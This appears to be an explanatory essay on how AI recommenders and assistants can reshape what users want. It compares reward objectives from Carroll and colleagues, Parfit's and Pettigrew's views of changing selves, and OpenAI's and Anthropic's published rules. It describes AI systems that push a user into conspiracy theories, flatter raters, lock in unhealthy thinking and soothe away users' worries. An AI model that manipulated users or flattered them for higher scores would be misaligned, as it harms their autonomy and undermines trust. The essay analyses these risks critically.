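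Recommenders trained to maximize total clicks over a long period have roughly this objective, since a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it can make other problems worse, such as clickbait. Clickbait pleases people when they click and then makes them distrust the site, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

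### Why the first preferences are no safer

A system could instead score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. It would then have no incentive to convert him, because he originally rated every conspiracy theory at −100.

But suppose the company first recorded Bob's preferences after he had become a conspiracy theorist. The system's best plan would be to keep him one. If he lost interest, it would draw him back in against his current wishes. Updating the record from time to time might not help, because converted Bob would ask for more of the same. This effect, called lock-in, could do real harm in a therapy chatbot. If a patient started out endorsing an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot would encourage it, even if he would have come to question it on his own.

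Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into writing and keep him writing. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it, scoring −10 at every step, but the assistant still acts on his original ambition.

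Under the rule, Alice's assistant would keep refusing her a burger even after her doctor had told her she could eat what she liked.

### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including the two above.

| Objective | Whose scores count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's, as they are at each step | Rewards the system for making people easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
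| Final reward | The person's, as they are at the end | Ignores what they wanted earlier, so any change they end up liking is allowed |
| Initial reward | The person's, as they were at the start | Locks in old preferences, or pushes the poet into a life he dislikes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's, as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still push the poet |
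| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must leave the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Often leaves nothing for the system to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind that somebody has judged to be the right one | Somebody has to make that judgement, and pursuing it can still change the person for the worse |
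| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward favours converting Bob even over a single step, since converted Bob gives the step 100 and unconverted Bob would give it 10. It may still seem reasonable, because people are often better judges of an experience afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Anything that wins the rater over by then, including flattery, will raise the score.

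ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal, and the last two letters stand for "unambiguously desirable". A plan qualifies only if

expected score of the plan ≥ expected score of doing nothing

for every state of mind the person could reach. Among the qualifying plans, the system picks one that it can't improve for one state of mind without making it worse for another. A shop could warn customers that a parcel will be late, for example, because patient and impatient customers would both rather know. It couldn't show Bob conspiracy theories, because original Bob would object.

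This rule protects Bob, but it depends heavily on what doing nothing means. If Alice asks for a burger and the assistant does nothing, no burger arrives. Health-conscious Alice prefers that to an order, so her veto blocks the order, and the rule in effect favors her earlier self.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their small, invented examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in a real product. The researchers also assume that the system knows what every possible version of a person wants, which strengthens the negative result because real systems have to guess. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it.

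### The same numbers with a different answer

Another of their examples suggests why no formula could determine which preferences a system should serve. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to work out. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic and is glad it did. From then on, she wants nudges even on days when she is tired and knows she won't welcome them.

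Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same scores as Bob. She rates a nudge at −100 when tired and 100 when energetic. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the feed should leave Bob alone (though some would call the nudge paternalistic). But a formula that uses only the scores gives the same answer in both cases, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

A fuller description could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the changes themselves, which would bring in their second-order preferences. Tired Diana might well like the idea of becoming someone who exercises, while original Bob would hate the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist. This would help in many cases, but converted Bob may be delighted that he changed, and the system would then have to choose between his second-order preferences from before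 and after the change.

### Earlier and later selves

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) illustrates this conflict with a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit a large estate. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her to, as he does in middle age.

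Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, and that this comes in degrees. The wife can reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the middle-aged man is too different to release her from it. By the same reasoning, an assistant that agreed to refuse Alice's requests would owe something to the Alice who asked it to.

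But this reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. If the later Alice is almost another person, the earlier Alice has no more right to choose her dinner than a stranger does. The earlier Alice can bind the later one only if they are the same person, and then it's hard to see why she can't change her mind. The nobleman's wife also had to consider the peasants, while Alice's burger mainly affects Alice. And a few months of takeaways don't turn anyone into a different person, so Parfit's argument carries little weight in most cases an assistant will meet.

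Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a compromise. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. The values of health-conscious Alice and hungry Alice would both count. This avoids lock-in and allows for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which change people in ways they couldn't have judged beforehand.

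The difficulty is in setting the weights. Suppose we apply the idea to Bob over three steps, giving original Bob's values a weight of w and his later self's values a weight of 1 − w. If the system shows him conspiracy theories throughout, original Bob scores the plan at −300 and converted Bob at 300. If it does nothing, Bob never changes and both selves score it at 30. Converting him is the better plan whenever

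w × (−300) + (1 − w) × 300 > 30,

which is true if w is below 0.45. So the answer depends on a number that nothing in the example supplies. It also depends on whether the two Bobs use the same scale. If converted Bob's feelings are really twice as strong as his scores suggest, converting him is better for any w below about 0.63.

Pettigrew was writing about people who choose for themselves. They can decide how much their future selves matter to them, and they have to live with the result. When an assistant does the weighing, its developer sets the weights and can also influence what the user's future selves will prefer. A developer that gives future selves a large weight has reason to make them easy to please, because that would raise the weighted average.

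### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should set limits on how they do it. In their account, a person has several layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of their identity, and values. A system should try to improve the person's well-being over time, but only by plans that meet five conditions:

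- *Inner coherence.* The system shouldn't set the layers against each other. Someone who works to support their family shouldn't end up working so much that the family suffers.
- *Reflective endorsement.* Looking back at the end, the person shouldn't strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence.* The system may move the person's preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have been.
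- *Epistemic integrity.* Factual errors that affect what the person wants shouldn't grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

These conditions can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If the conspiracy theories are false, converting Bob violates the condition on factual errors, while Diana can become energetic without believing anything untrue. The conditions also partly address the assistant that soothed Alice. It violated the condition on factual errors if it left her thinking that fast food was harmless for her. If she understands the risks and still prefers the burger, that condition doesn't apply.

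Reflective endorsement has the same flaw as final reward because it also relies on the person's final state of mind. Bob, for example, would endorse his conversion once he had been converted.

A different problem with bounded influence is that it penalises lasting changes more than passing ones, and lasting changes include most of the good ones. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between a person's preferences and the baseline at every step, then compare the sum of the gaps with a budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant raises someone's interest in cooking by 0.2 and never mentions it again. If the interest lasts, a budget of 5 runs out after 25 steps, even though the assistant did nothing after the first.

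The main objection is that somebody has to decide which developments are good. A limit on influence would stop a system from freeing someone from an addiction as well as from creating one. Kanwal and Tran accept this, and say that intervention may be necessary where existing preferences involve addiction, violence or discrimination, but somebody then has to list the harmful preferences. They also leave open how large the budget should be, which baseline to use, and how to measure disagreement between the layers.

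Their defence is that developers already make such judgements whenever they design a system, and that writing them down lets other people challenge them. That is a good argument for publishing the rules, but it doesn't show that a developer has the authority to set them or that users would agree with them.

### What developers have written

For now, developers set the rules, and some publish them. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version built around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

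*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a new passage from the Model Spec on the conflict between what people ask for and what they might want on reflection. OpenAI doesn't want a model that follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval", but it also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of their regret as "a decision the user has already made".

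OpenAI also has a rule for a case very like Alice's, in which a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a lava cake, the model checks with them before placing the order, unless they add that they know what they said before. The model therefore follows the user's current preference, after at most one reminder.

thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more tightly than this, or at least to make an earlier rule considerably harder to undo. The phone experiment gives some support to this view, since participants were willing, on average, to give up money to keep their time limits. A developer could let users choose a delay, so that cancelling a rule took effect the next morning. Alice would keep the right to change her mind but couldn't use it in the middle of a craving.

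None of this would help Alice if her assistant had soothed away her worries, because she would calmly cancel her old rule and mean it. To protect her, a developer needs rules about what the assistant does before she changes her mind.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit instead of revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out the crudest engagement optimisation, but OpenAI still has to judge which time is beneficial, and it can't tell that from the length of a visit.

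Other rules concern flattery and personalisation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can ask a model to take a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't take one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. When it helps someone compare job offers, it can use priorities they mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them. This gives modest protection against lock-in, because someone who no longer cares about predictable hours can say so.

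Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue, which thezvi contrasts with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

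Reflection is a better standard than a thumbs-up, but a year of nightly conversations may have shaped the values a person reflects with, as with Friedman's obedient wife. Claude also has to predict what they would conclude, and a wrong prediction could make it either paternalistic or too compliant.

Published rules also describe what a company intends, which may differ from what its models do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, cites the GPT-4o update that flattered users as an example of a model breaking them.

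Outsiders can test some of these rules in minutes by telling a model to refuse them sweets and then asking for a lava cake. To check whether a model serves its users' long-term interests, they would need to follow randomly assigned users for months and agree beforehand on which changes would count as harm.
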